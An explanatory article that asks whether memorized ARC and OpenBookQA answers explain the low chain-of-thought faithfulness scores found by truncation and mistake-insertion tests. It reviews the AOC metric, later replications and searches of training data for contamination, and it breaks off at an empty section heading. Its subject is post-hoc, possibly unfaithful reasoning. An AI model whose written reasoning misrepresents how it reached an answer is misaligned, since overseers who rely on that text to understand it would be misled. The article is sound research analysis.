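# Memorized ARC and OpenBookQA answers as a possible cause of post-hoc chain-of-thought

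## Which datasets and reasoning tests are at issue, and what did the tests find?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Many developers and safety researchers would like to treat this text as an account of how the model reached its answer, because text is far easier to read than a network's internal computations. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by cutting the reasoning off early or adding an error to it, then checking whether the model still gave the same answer. The answer often changed on algebra problems but hardly ever on ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of school science questions.

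One interpretation is that the written reasoning does not affect the model's answers to these science questions. But both question sets have been on the web since 2018, answers included, and language models learn largely from web text. A model that has seen a question in training may remember the answer, in which case the low score reflects the choice of questions more than any general habit of the model. The questions may also be easy enough that a model that knows some science can answer them without working them out.

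Faithfulness means how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that introduced these tests, takes this definition from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Post-hoc reasoning is written after the model has already settled on its answer, so it does not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that does affect the answer can still misdescribe the process. They claim only that post-hoc reasoning leaves more room for unfaithfulness.

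Contamination means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions, with or without their answers. A memorized item is a question that the model answers as it does because that question, or a close copy, was in its training data. Contamination makes memorized items possible but does not guarantee them, since a model can train on questions without retaining the answers.

### ARC and OpenBookQA

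ARC here means the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, March 2018), from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), introduced the dataset. It has 7,787 multiple-choice science questions, usually with four options, that examiners wrote for standardized tests for pupils in third to ninth grade. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, September 2018), from AI2 and Heidelberg University, introduced OpenBookQA, which has 5,957 four-option questions about elementary science.

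| Question set | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 2,376 | 5,197 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 1,172 | 2,590 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 500 | 500 | 5,957 |

Clark and colleagues divided the questions into ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge by running two simple programs on each one. A question went into ARC-Challenge only if both programs got it wrong. One program searched 280 gigabytes of web text for a sentence that contained words from both the question and an answer option. The other measured how much more often words from the question occur near words from each option than chance would predict. The split has little to do with how hard the questions are for children. Eighth-grade questions, for instance, make up about 41% of each set.

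ARC-Easy consists, by construction, of questions whose answers 2018 web text already stated or strongly hinted at. For example, a question about what property of air a barometer measures is in ARC-Easy because many web pages contain sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." A model could learn such answers from ordinary science pages without ever seeing the exam question. A question about which property of a mineral one can determine by looking at it is in ARC-Challenge because no web sentence directly gives the answer, luster, and "mineral" tends to appear near "hardness", which is one of the wrong options. A model could also pick up Challenge answers from web text, though less directly. In an informal sample, Clark and colleagues judged that their own collection of 14 million web sentences mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions.

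ARC's questions come from real exams, so some were in circulation before the dataset existed. About 43% of ARC had already appeared in a 2016 contest that AI2 ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Roughly a third of ARC comes from named public testing programs, including 632 questions from Massachusetts, 525 from the New York Regents exams and 211 from an international assessment with rounds going back to 1995. Exam boards publish some of their old tests for practice, and Clark and colleagues spent months searching for such material, so copies of many of these questions were probably online well before 2018. The other two thirds, 5,128 questions, came from a content partner that AI2 keeps anonymous, and it is unclear whether those questions were ever on the open web.

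Crowd workers wrote OpenBookQA's questions from scratch. Each worker saw one of 1,326 core science facts, thought of a second, everyday fact to combine with it, and wrote a question that needed both. The worker then revised the question until a retrieval program and a word-association program both failed on it. Five other workers tried to answer it, and it passed only if at least four succeeded. This step removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions, and an expert filtered the development and test sets once more. Because the questions were new, a copy in a model's training data almost certainly comes from the dataset itself, whereas a copy of an ARC question could also come from the Kaggle contest or a state's old exam booklet.

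The answers to both test sets are public, whereas some benchmarks keep theirs on a private server so that models can't memorize them. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) list the copies they downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. They also computed accuracy on both test sets, which requires the answer keys. The OpenBookQA release also includes the science fact behind each training and development question.

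*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful contrast to ARC and OpenBookQA. Its 8,678 questions come from China's national civil service examination, and professional translators put them into English. Each question comes with a short passage that supplies most of the necessary facts, so answering depends mainly on drawing the right inference, and outside knowledge helps little.

### Three ways to answer without reasoning

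In one sample question from Mihaylov and colleagues, the test-taker must choose which of four things would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, some cotton candy or a cotton hat. The intended reasoning has two steps. Steel is a metal, and metals conduct heat, so the answer is the spoon.

A model can pick the spoon in at least three ways that don't involve writing out those steps. It may have memorized the item, because the question and its answer appeared together in the training data, so that the first words of the question are enough to produce the answer. It may instead use fact recall, which here means answering from general knowledge without having seen the question. Plenty of text mentions that metal spoons get hot in soup, and a model that has learned this can pick the spoon the first time it is given the question.

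The last way is to guess from the four options alone. Three are soft, two of those have "cotton" in their names, and the spoon is the only metal object, so a guess has a decent chance of being right.

Guessing from the answer options alone works surprisingly often on OpenBookQA. Mihaylov and colleagues trained small neural networks on the training questions and hid the question text from some of them. A network that judged each option by its plausibility alone got 49.6% of the test questions right, and one that looked for the odd one out got 50.2%, compared with 25% by chance. These methods work because the worker who writes a question writes the correct answer first and then invents three wrong ones, which tend to resemble each other. A large language model may or may not exploit such patterns.

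A test that only checks whether the answer changes when the reasoning does cannot distinguish these routes, because in all of them the answer is set before the first sentence of the chain of thought. A low score on such a test for ARC or OpenBookQA therefore cannot by itself show that the model remembered anything.

### How the two tests work

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned on human feedback. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected explicit reasoning to help: the two ARC sets, OpenBookQA, LogiQA, AQuA (algebra word problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

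The researchers had the assistant think step by step 100 times for each question, with some randomness in the wording. After each sample, they asked it for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option. A program then split the reasoning into sentences and counted each one as a step. The samples averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

The truncation test, which the paper calls early answering, cuts a chain of thought short and asks the model for its answer again. The experimenters replaced a four-sentence chain of thought, for example, with versions containing zero, one, two and three of its sentences. They measured how often the answer matched the one the model gave after the complete reasoning. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, the four sentences made no difference to the outcome. The same-answer rate is the share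 of questions that a model answers identically with the full reasoning and with none.

In the mistake-insertion test, the experimenters replaced one sentence of the assistant's reasoning with an incorrect version and left everything before it unchanged. A pretrained language model without the assistant's fine-tuning wrote the incorrect sentence. The assistant then continued the reasoning from the mistake and answered. On one AQuA problem, the mistake changed the assistant's answer, which shows that the reasoning mattered on this problem. In it, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant originally multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

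An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in this second test. The mistake may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected it without comment in the sentences that followed. The authors also estimated that the procedure produced a plausible error at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the samples had no plausible error. Both problems make the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

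### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarized each task with one number, the area over the curve (AOC). The curve plots how often the answer stays the same against how much of the reasoning the model has seen, and the AOC is the area between this curve and the 100% line. It is near 0 when the answer hardly ever changes, and higher the more the answer depends on the reasoning.

Write $s_k$ for the share of samples that keep the original answer when the model sees only the first $k$ of $n$ sentences. With all $n$ sentences nothing has changed, so $s_n = 1$. If one adds up the area in trapezoids, as Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, did for curves of the same kind, the score for reasoning of length $n$ is

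$$\text{AOC}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{(1-s_k)+(1-s_{k+1})}{2}$$

In an invented task, every chain of reasoning has four sentences. The model gives its original answer 60% of the time with no reasoning, 70% after one sentence, 90% after two, and 100% after three and four. The gaps to the 100% line are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0. The four trapezoids between these points have average heights of 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by four gives an AOC of 0.15.

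Now suppose the model starts at 96% and moves through 98%, 98% and 99% to 100%. The same sum gives 0.0175, or about 0.02, which is the score the real assistant got on ARC-Easy.

Samples differ in length, so the paper computes an AOC for each length and averages them, weighted by how common each length is. If 40% of the samples had four sentences and an AOC of 0.15, and the other 60% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.20, the task's AOC would be 0.18.

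In practice, the AOC does not reach 1. A model that guessed blindly among four options until it read the last of four sentences would match its original answer a quarter of the time by chance, giving an AOC of about 0.66. An AOC of 0.44 is therefore much closer to full dependence on the reasoning than it looks. The mistake-insertion test uses the same calculation, except that the horizontal axis shows how much of the reasoning came before the mistake.

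### What the 2023 tests found

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistake insertion | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
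| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The three science sets have the lowest scores on both tests. Lanham and colleagues report that the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on these sets, against more than 60% for AQuA. The two tests rank the eight tasks in almost the same order, which is some evidence that neither result depends on one procedure. Mistake insertion gives higher scores than truncation on all eight tasks. This makes sense because truncation only withholds text, while an inserted mistake pushes the model toward a wrong answer, which sometimes worked even on ARC-Easy.

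LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, even though reasoning improved the assistant's accuracy there by about one point. The reasoning evidently changed many answers, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. No-CoT accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer at once, is a better guide to the AOC than the accuracy gained from reasoning. It is highest on the three science sets. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies on its reasoning when it cannot do the task otherwise, and they followed this up with experiments on model size and on addition problems.

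All eight question sets were public before the experiment, AQuA since 2017 and LogiQA since 2020, so public availability cannot explain the difference between ARC and AQuA. If memorized answers explain it, the science questions must have been more common in the training data or easier to remember. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how common they were, because the paper identifies the model only by its size and its training data are not public.

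The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal process, so they could not confirm that a low AOC means unfaithful reasoning. The results also come from one 2023 model, several generations behind the assistants of 2026.

### What later studies found on the same questions

The science questions have also ranked low in other models, though the size of the effect varies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and fine-tuned on human feedback, using 300 questions each from OpenBookQA and three other sets. Adding a mistake to an ordinary chain of thought changed 9.6% of answers on average and had the least effect on OpenBookQA. Truncating the chain of thought had fairly similar effects on all four sets.

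Another result in the same paper suggests that a low score is not a fixed property of the questions. When the model split each question into subquestions, answered each in a separate context, and then used the results to answer the original question, planted mistakes changed 33.6% of answers on average. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenBookQA as on the other datasets. The greater dependence on reasoning came with lower accuracy on OpenBookQA, which fell from 91.0% with an ordinary chain of thought to 85.7%.

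Bentham and colleagues repeated part of the original study on open models, with the same eight question sets. They measured only the same-answer rate. For Llama 2 70B, the largest model of Meta's 2023 family, the figures for the science sets and the two contrast cases were these:

| Task | Same-answer rate (%) | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92 | 92 | 92 |
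| ARC-Challenge | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| OpenBookQA | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| LogiQA | 58 | 44 | 42 |
| AQuA | 39 | 26 | 35 |

The order is the same as in 2023, but "hardly ever changes" is too strong for this model. On ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, about a quarter of the answers changed when the model reasoned first, while accuracy stayed the same. Some of these changes are presumably due to chance, since the experimenters sampled the reasoning with some randomness. Still, a model that had firmly memorized most of these items should not have changed its answer on so many.

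Bentham and colleagues also found that a model can have a perfect same-answer rate without knowing the answers. The smallest model they tried, a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, favored one letter, so it gave the same answer with and without reasoning on each of 500 ARC-Easy questions, though it was right on only 22.8% of them. When they shuffled the options differently for the two conditions, its same-answer rate fell to 25%, which is chance. After the same shuffling, Llama 2 70B still gave matching answers on 89% of ARC-Easy and 75% of ARC-Challenge. Its consistency therefore comes from the content of the options, however it knows which one is right.

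The evidence on ARC is harder to interpret for recent commercial models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including ARC-Challenge. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured how often the answer changed, which they call step necessity. It was at most 15% on all six tasks for Claude Opus, but between 74% and 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on every task except a set of medical questions. Taken at face value, the reasoning on the same science questions has little effect on Claude Opus's answers but is essential to o4-mini's, which would be hard to explain by the questions alone.

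Both figures deserve some suspicion. Deleting a single sentence is a much milder intervention than truncation. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer near the end of the reasoning. If that statement survives the deletion, the model can copy it, so a low step necessity may show only that the answer was still there to copy. The o4-mini figure may instead be too high. On one of the six tasks, labeling film reviews as positive or negative, deleting one sentence changed the answer 88% of the time, while random guessing would have changed it about half the time. A rate that far above chance looks more like the result of counting missing or unreadable answers as changes than of the model relying on each step, and the same fault could affect the ARC-Challenge score.

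Reasoning now has little room to improve scores on OpenBookQA. *In Case You Missed It* (December 2024) describes the dataset as "essentially solved", with Qwen 2.5 72B scoring 96% and people about 92%. However, scores depend heavily on the format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% when it had to judge each option separately and 89% when it saw all four together. The faithfulness tests show all the options together, which is the format in which models score highest and can compare the options or guess from them.

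In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models, using OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They trained each model on the samples of its own reasoning that scored best on one faithfulness measure, then checked its scores on the others. Four of the measures are tests that alter the reasoning text, for example by truncating it or inserting mistakes. Among these four, training on one improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. The tests evidently measure somewhat different things, so a low score on one is weak evidence about faithfulness as a whole.

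In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of five open models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, LogiQA and a set of math problems. They kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which a truncation test counts as post-hoc. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features, to find the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features made the model much less confident in its direct answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

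So even when the answer stays the same, the written reasoning may still draw on what supports the answer, though Wang and colleagues also found that the text does not always mention that support. The drop in confidence does not show what kind of support it is. A feature that matters for the steel spoon question could encode the fact that metals conduct heat or be a trace of having seen the question.

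## How much of ARC and OpenBookQA appears in training data?

A model can only have memorized a test question if the question or a close copy was in its training data. AI companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, but researchers have searched large public collections of web text, and a few developers have reported searches of their own data. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte public collection of filtered web pages, about a third of ARC's test questions and 16% of OpenBookQA's appear almost word for word. Another group flagged less than 0.1% of the questions, but it searched only a small sample of text from DCLM, so both figures can be right.

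Researchers can check training data for a benchmark by searching for a marker from the benchmark's files or for the words of its questions. The ARC and OpenBookQA files contain no marker, so researchers have to search for the words.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark makers put in their files. It is typically a sentence asking developers not to train on the data, followed by a random identifier of 32 letters and digits. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that Google coordinated, helped make the practice common in the early 2020s.

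A developer can search for the identifier before training and remove every document that contains it. An outsider can check for copies that got through by giving the finished model the start of the marker and seeing whether it produces the rest. Identifiers of the usual type contain 122 random bits, so the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. A model that produces the right one was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

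A model's ability to reproduce a benchmark's canary string doesn't prove that it trained on the questions, because people also quote canary strings in discussions of contamination that include no benchmark questions. A model may also have trained on the benchmark files and be unable to reproduce the string, either because the string appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorize it or because the developer removed it and kept the questions.

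Canaries also fail when someone copies a question without the marker, as people quoting a single question are likely to do. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *INFINI-GRAM MINI* that the Pile, a collection of training text from 2020, contains an OpenBookQA question about what a red-tailed hawk would swoop down on, together with the answer, a gecko. The text comes from a research paper that used the question as an illustration, so a canary in the dataset's files would not have kept that paper out of the Pile.

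ARC and OpenBookQA have no canaries. Both came out in 2018, before canaries became common, and their question files contain little besides an item number, the question, the options and the letter of the correct answer. The unrelated puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, do have canaries, but reproducing one of those does not show that a model has seen questions from ARC or OpenBookQA.

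### Searching for the words of a question

Researchers usually search for the questions themselves by looking for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words that a test question shares with a training document. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established this approach.

The researchers searched the training data for benchmark text twice. Before training, they looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. They deleted each run along with a 200-character window around it, and dropped a document entirely if these deletions split it into more than ten pieces. They made an exception for runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most were stock phrases such as legal boilerplate.

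Later, they measured how much overlap remained, and this time they adjusted the length of the run to each dataset. Let $L_5$ be the 5th percentile of item length in words, so that about 5% of the items are shorter. For ordinary language tasks, the length of the run was

$$N = \min(13, \max(8, L_5))$$

An item counted as dirty if any run of N words in it appeared anywhere in the training data, and clean otherwise. N was 8 for OpenBookQA, 11 for ARC-Easy and 12 for ARC-Challenge. The search ignored capitalization and punctuation.

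The OpenBookQA question about the steel spoon, "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", is only ten words long, so a search with a fixed 13-word window can't find it, even if a web page contains the whole question. An eight-word window gives three runs to search for, starting at "Which", "of" and "these", and a single match is enough.

Adding the answer options to the search text is of limited help, because every 13-word run would include at least part of an option, and a web page would need to have the same options in the same order to match. If the page prints "A)" before the first option and the search text doesn't, the extra letter breaks any match that crosses it.

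Short windows can instead flag questions that aren't in the training data. The phrase "Which of the following is an example of" is eight words long and occurs in quizzes on many subjects. With an eight-word window, a question that starts this way would count as dirty even if the training data contained nothing else from it.

After filtering, 31 of 500 OpenBookQA test questions were still dirty on this measure, as were 31 of 1,144 from ARC-Challenge and 89 of 2,268 from ARC-Easy. OpenBookQA has the highest rate, at 6%, perhaps because the 13-word filter could not remove its shortest questions. However, an eight-word window also produces more chance matches.

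Some of these dirty items may not have been in GPT-3's training data, since Brown and colleagues searched their whole corpus but trained on only 40% of its filtered web documents. After training, they also found that a bug had kept the filter from working on long documents such as books, and retraining would have cost too much.

### What the searches found

Google researchers used nearly the same method on a corpus they had apparently not filtered for test questions. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model they trained in 2021 on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. They found that 95 of 299 ARC-Challenge validation questions were dirty, along with 185 of 570 from ARC-Easy and 100 of 500 from OpenBookQA. Although the model is obsolete, these counts are still useful because they describe data that a company actually used for training.

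Xu and colleagues built a search engine for much larger collections and used a different rule. From each question they took every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word. They then calculated the share of these strings that occur somewhere in the collection:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of the question's strings that occur in the collection}}{\text{number of strings in the question}}$$

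A question was classed as dirty if η was at least 80%, suspicious if it was between 20% and 80%, and clean if it was below 20%. A question with 20 such strings is therefore dirty only if at least 16 of them occur in the training data. This is usually much stricter than GPT-3's rule, which requires only one match.

However, a single match can make a very short question dirty. The heat question is 54 characters long, so it has only one 50-character string that starts at a word. The researchers searched only for the question text, without the answer options, and could miss copies with small differences in spelling or capitalization.

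In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) sampled up to one million documents from each of four collections, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages. They flagged an item if any 13 consecutive words from its question and options appeared in a sample.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each search flagged. Du and colleagues checked the validation questions, Kim and colleagues checked all the questions, and the others checked the test questions.

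| Search | Text searched | ARC-Challenge (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3's corpus, after filtering | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Du and colleagues | GLaM's corpus | 31.8 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | The Pile | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | DCLM-baseline | 32.6 | 32.3 | 15.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Web crawl, January 2025 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 14.6 |
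| Xu and colleagues | Web crawl, February 2025 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 30.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sample of DCLM | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sample of FineWeb-Edu | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) compared questions from several benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, with a 100-billion-token portion of FineWeb-Edu. For each question, they found the longest string it shared with that text. Their charts don't give counts, but some ARC-Easy questions appeared almost in full. For example, one web page contains a question about which material would best insulate an icehouse, with all four options. Questions with this much overlap usually had fewer than ten such matches.

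Researchers found matches for about a third of the ARC questions they checked in GLaM's corpus, and for nearly the same share in DCLM-baseline, although the two checks used different rules and different questions. Chance matches on stock phrases are unlikely to explain this. Of the 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions that Xu and colleagues looked for in DCLM-baseline, their detailed table lists 341 as dirty (their summary gives 326) and only 4 as suspicious. Almost every question was either there nearly in full or mostly absent, so a somewhat different threshold would hardly have changed the result.

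The rates also vary widely between crawls a month apart. From January to February 2025, OpenBookQA's rate doubled, while ARC-Challenge's fell by two thirds. My best explanation, which would be hard to test, is that many copies probably sit together on a few pages, such as quiz sites or pages that display the dataset, which some crawls include and others miss.

The Anthropic assistant used in the 2023 faithfulness tests was presumably trained on web text up to about 2022. DCLM-baseline also runs to 2022, so it is a better guide to the assistant's training data than the Pile or the 2025 crawls.

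The memorization explanation suggests that the science questions were more common in training data than the other sets in those tests, and the counts also allow a rough check of this. In DCLM-baseline, only 3.1% of AGIEval items were dirty. This fits the explanation, because AGIEval is a collection of exam questions that includes some from AQuA and LogiQA, the two sets on which reasoning mattered most.

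MMLU and HellaSwag fit the memorization explanation less well. Both had an AOC of 0.12 on the truncation test, but 27.7% of the MMLU questions were dirty, while none of the HellaSwag items were dirty and about a third were suspicious. Neither comparison is strong evidence, since Anthropic's training data may have differed a lot from DCLM-baseline.

### Why the rates differ so much

The lowest figures in the table come from Kim and colleagues, and the small size of their samples is probably the main reason. Their full DCLM source has 630 million documents, so a sample of one million contains about one document in 630. If each of ARC's 7,787 questions appeared in exactly one DCLM document, the sample would contain about 12 of the questions on average. If a third of them did, it would contain about four. The researchers found three, two from ARC-Challenge and one from ARC-Easy, which is compatible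 with a third of ARC being somewhere in DCLM.

They also searched for test questions to exclude from their scoring, and flagged 2 ARC-Challenge and 8 ARC-Easy items in DCLM, and 4 ARC-Challenge and 6 ARC-Easy items in FineWeb-Edu. They do not say how many documents they searched. If they searched all 630 million, the result would be hard to reconcile with that of Xu and colleagues. The 13-word window would not be enough to explain the gap. GPT-3's settings imply that only about 5% of ARC items have fewer than 11 or 12 words, so most should be long enough for a 13-word search to find a full copy.

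Window length matters more for OpenBookQA than for ARC because many OpenBookQA questions are short. The near-zero rates that Kim and colleagues report for OpenBookQA are therefore even less informative than those for ARC.

Filtering can raise or lower the rate. The developers of GPT-3 and GLaM used similar methods to count test items that overlapped with their training data, but the rate for ARC-Challenge was 2.7% in one corpus and 31.8% in the other. GPT-3's developers had already removed the 13-word matches they could find, which probably explains much of the difference.

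Filtering for quality may instead raise the rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that DCLM-baseline has more benchmark questions than a 2025 crawl because it is larger and draws high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. Its developers' definition of quality may have contributed. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they trained their filter to prefer text resembling posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a set of instructions with responses. They chose these examples by testing candidates against benchmarks. Such a filter would plausibly keep homework help and quiz pages that a random sample of the web would mostly lack.

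### How often the answer is there too

A search for the question alone can turn up pages that don't contain the answer. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case in DROP, a reading test that pairs each question with a passage. Their search flagged more than 90% of its items, but the matching documents contained only the passages, not the questions or answers.

To find out how common this is, Xu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini read one matching snippet for each dirty item in their 24 benchmarks. The combined results for all benchmarks are below.

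| What the snippet contained | DCLM-baseline (%) | Web crawl, January 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and exact answer | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Question, and answer in other words | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the answer | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the figures for DCLM-baseline hold for the science questions in particular, the dataset contains about 28% of ARC-Challenge questions and 13% of OpenBookQA questions, along with their answers.

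These estimates could be too high. GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to check whether the correct option appeared in the snippet, and a page that lists all four options always includes the correct one. GPT-4o-mini did put one such case, an ARC-Easy question about the distance between galaxies, in the no-answer group, although the page listed the correct option, "light-year", with the others. But it may have counted other pages that only list the options. The icehouse page in FineWeb-Edu also goes straight from the four options to the next question without indicating which one is right.

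The estimates could also be too low. GPT-4o-mini received only about 850 characters from one page per item, so the excerpt could have left out the answer key, which is often at the end of a quiz. Other copies of the same question may have included the answer.

Chance matches are a particular worry for OpenBookQA because its questions are short. In the Pile, 54 of OpenBookQA's 500 test questions were dirty, a far higher rate than for ARC. But GPT-4o-mini judged only 3.1% of all dirty items in the Pile, about 11 across all benchmarks, to be matches with unrelated text, so most of the 54 seem to be real copies.

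### Paraphrased copies

All these searches look for exact wording. A quiz that asks whether a steel spoon or a cotton hat conducts heat better has much the same content as the OpenBookQA question, but shares no long run of words with it.

In 2026, researchers searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model from AI2, for paraphrased copies of test items. They represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers to find the passages closest to each test item, then used another language model to judge whether these passages were equivalent to the item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long invented stories.

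The study that measured rates for MBPP and MuSR did not look for equivalents of ARC or OpenBookQA questions, so we don't know how often those appear in training data. I expect the rate to be closer to MBPP's than to MuSR's, because many people independently write short quiz questions about conductors or barometers, but are unlikely to write a long story like MuSR's by chance.

Some near-copies come from other benchmarks. Bordt and colleagues cite an ARC-Easy question about a toy boat, whose answer is that waves transfer energy, and an MMLU question that asks what a wave transfers. A developer could remove every copy of ARC from the training data and still leave this answer in. Bordt and colleagues removed about half of the ARC-Easy questions to keep such pairs from distorting their experiments. They caution that the filter was aggressive and that the number removed does not reflect the number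 of real duplicates.

In school science, a paraphrased copy of a question is hard to distinguish from ordinary text. The sentence "Steel conducts heat much better than cotton" gives the answer to the heat question without being a copy of it, and a model that learned from it would be using fact recall. Most of ARC-Easy's answers were on the web in some form anyway, because of how its makers selected the questions.

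Text that resembles ARC questions can raise ARC scores without containing the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method for ranking web documents by their similarity to the training questions of benchmarks, including both ARC sets. The researchers first removed n-gram matches with the test questions. Models trained on the top-ranked documents needed about half as much compute to match the average accuracy of models trained on DCLM-baseline. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark question, so most were probably related text rather than paraphrased copies.

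Kim and colleagues got a similar result with a cruder method. They selected the 20% of DCLM documents whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. A small model trained on these documents got 68.9% of ARC-Easy right, compared with 62.9% for one trained on random documents. The researchers then deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, selected again and retrained. The average gain on the seven benchmarks fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Exact copies of long questions were evidently not the main cause of the gain, but a 13-word filter would have missed paraphrases and the shortest OpenBookQA questions.

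### Training questions in instruction data

Developers also train on some of these questions deliberately. Both datasets have official training splits with answers, and anyone may use them to teach a model to answer questions. Several well-known mixtures of fine-tuning data include them:

- FLAN, a collection of tasks that Google rewrote as instructions in 2021, includes ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA.
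- UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from AI2 (2020), trained on both datasets.
- T0, an instruction-following model from the research collaboration BigScience (2021), did not train on either, but its variant T0+ trained on both.

Later developers have often reused FLAN in their own training mixtures, so a model may have trained on these questions even if its developer never specifically chose them.

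Training on a benchmark's training split can teach a model to answer without reasoning, even though the test split contains different questions. Mihaylov and colleagues' small networks correctly guessed about half of OpenBookQA's test questions using patterns in the answer options. A language model trained on OpenBookQA's training split could learn the same patterns. It would then choose an answer before writing any reasoning, without having memorized the question.

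Test questions can also end up in fine-tuning data by accident. The researchers who searched Olmo 3's training data found that its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which AI2 had reported the model's score. The counts for ARC and OpenBookQA all come from pretraining text, so they don't include any copies in fine-tuning data.

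## When does a model that has seen a question remember the answer?

A language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times and retains little of it word for word. Whether it remembers the answer to a test question depends mainly on how many copies of the question it saw, whether those copies included the answer, how large the model is, and how much other text it trained on afterwards. Researchers have measured these effects by adding benchmark questions to training data. In small models, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but enough later training erased even the effect of 144 copies.

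Of the three science sets, these experiments added questions only from ARC-Easy, so any conclusion about ARC-Challenge or OpenBookQA has to come from results on similar benchmarks.

### Copies, model size and later training

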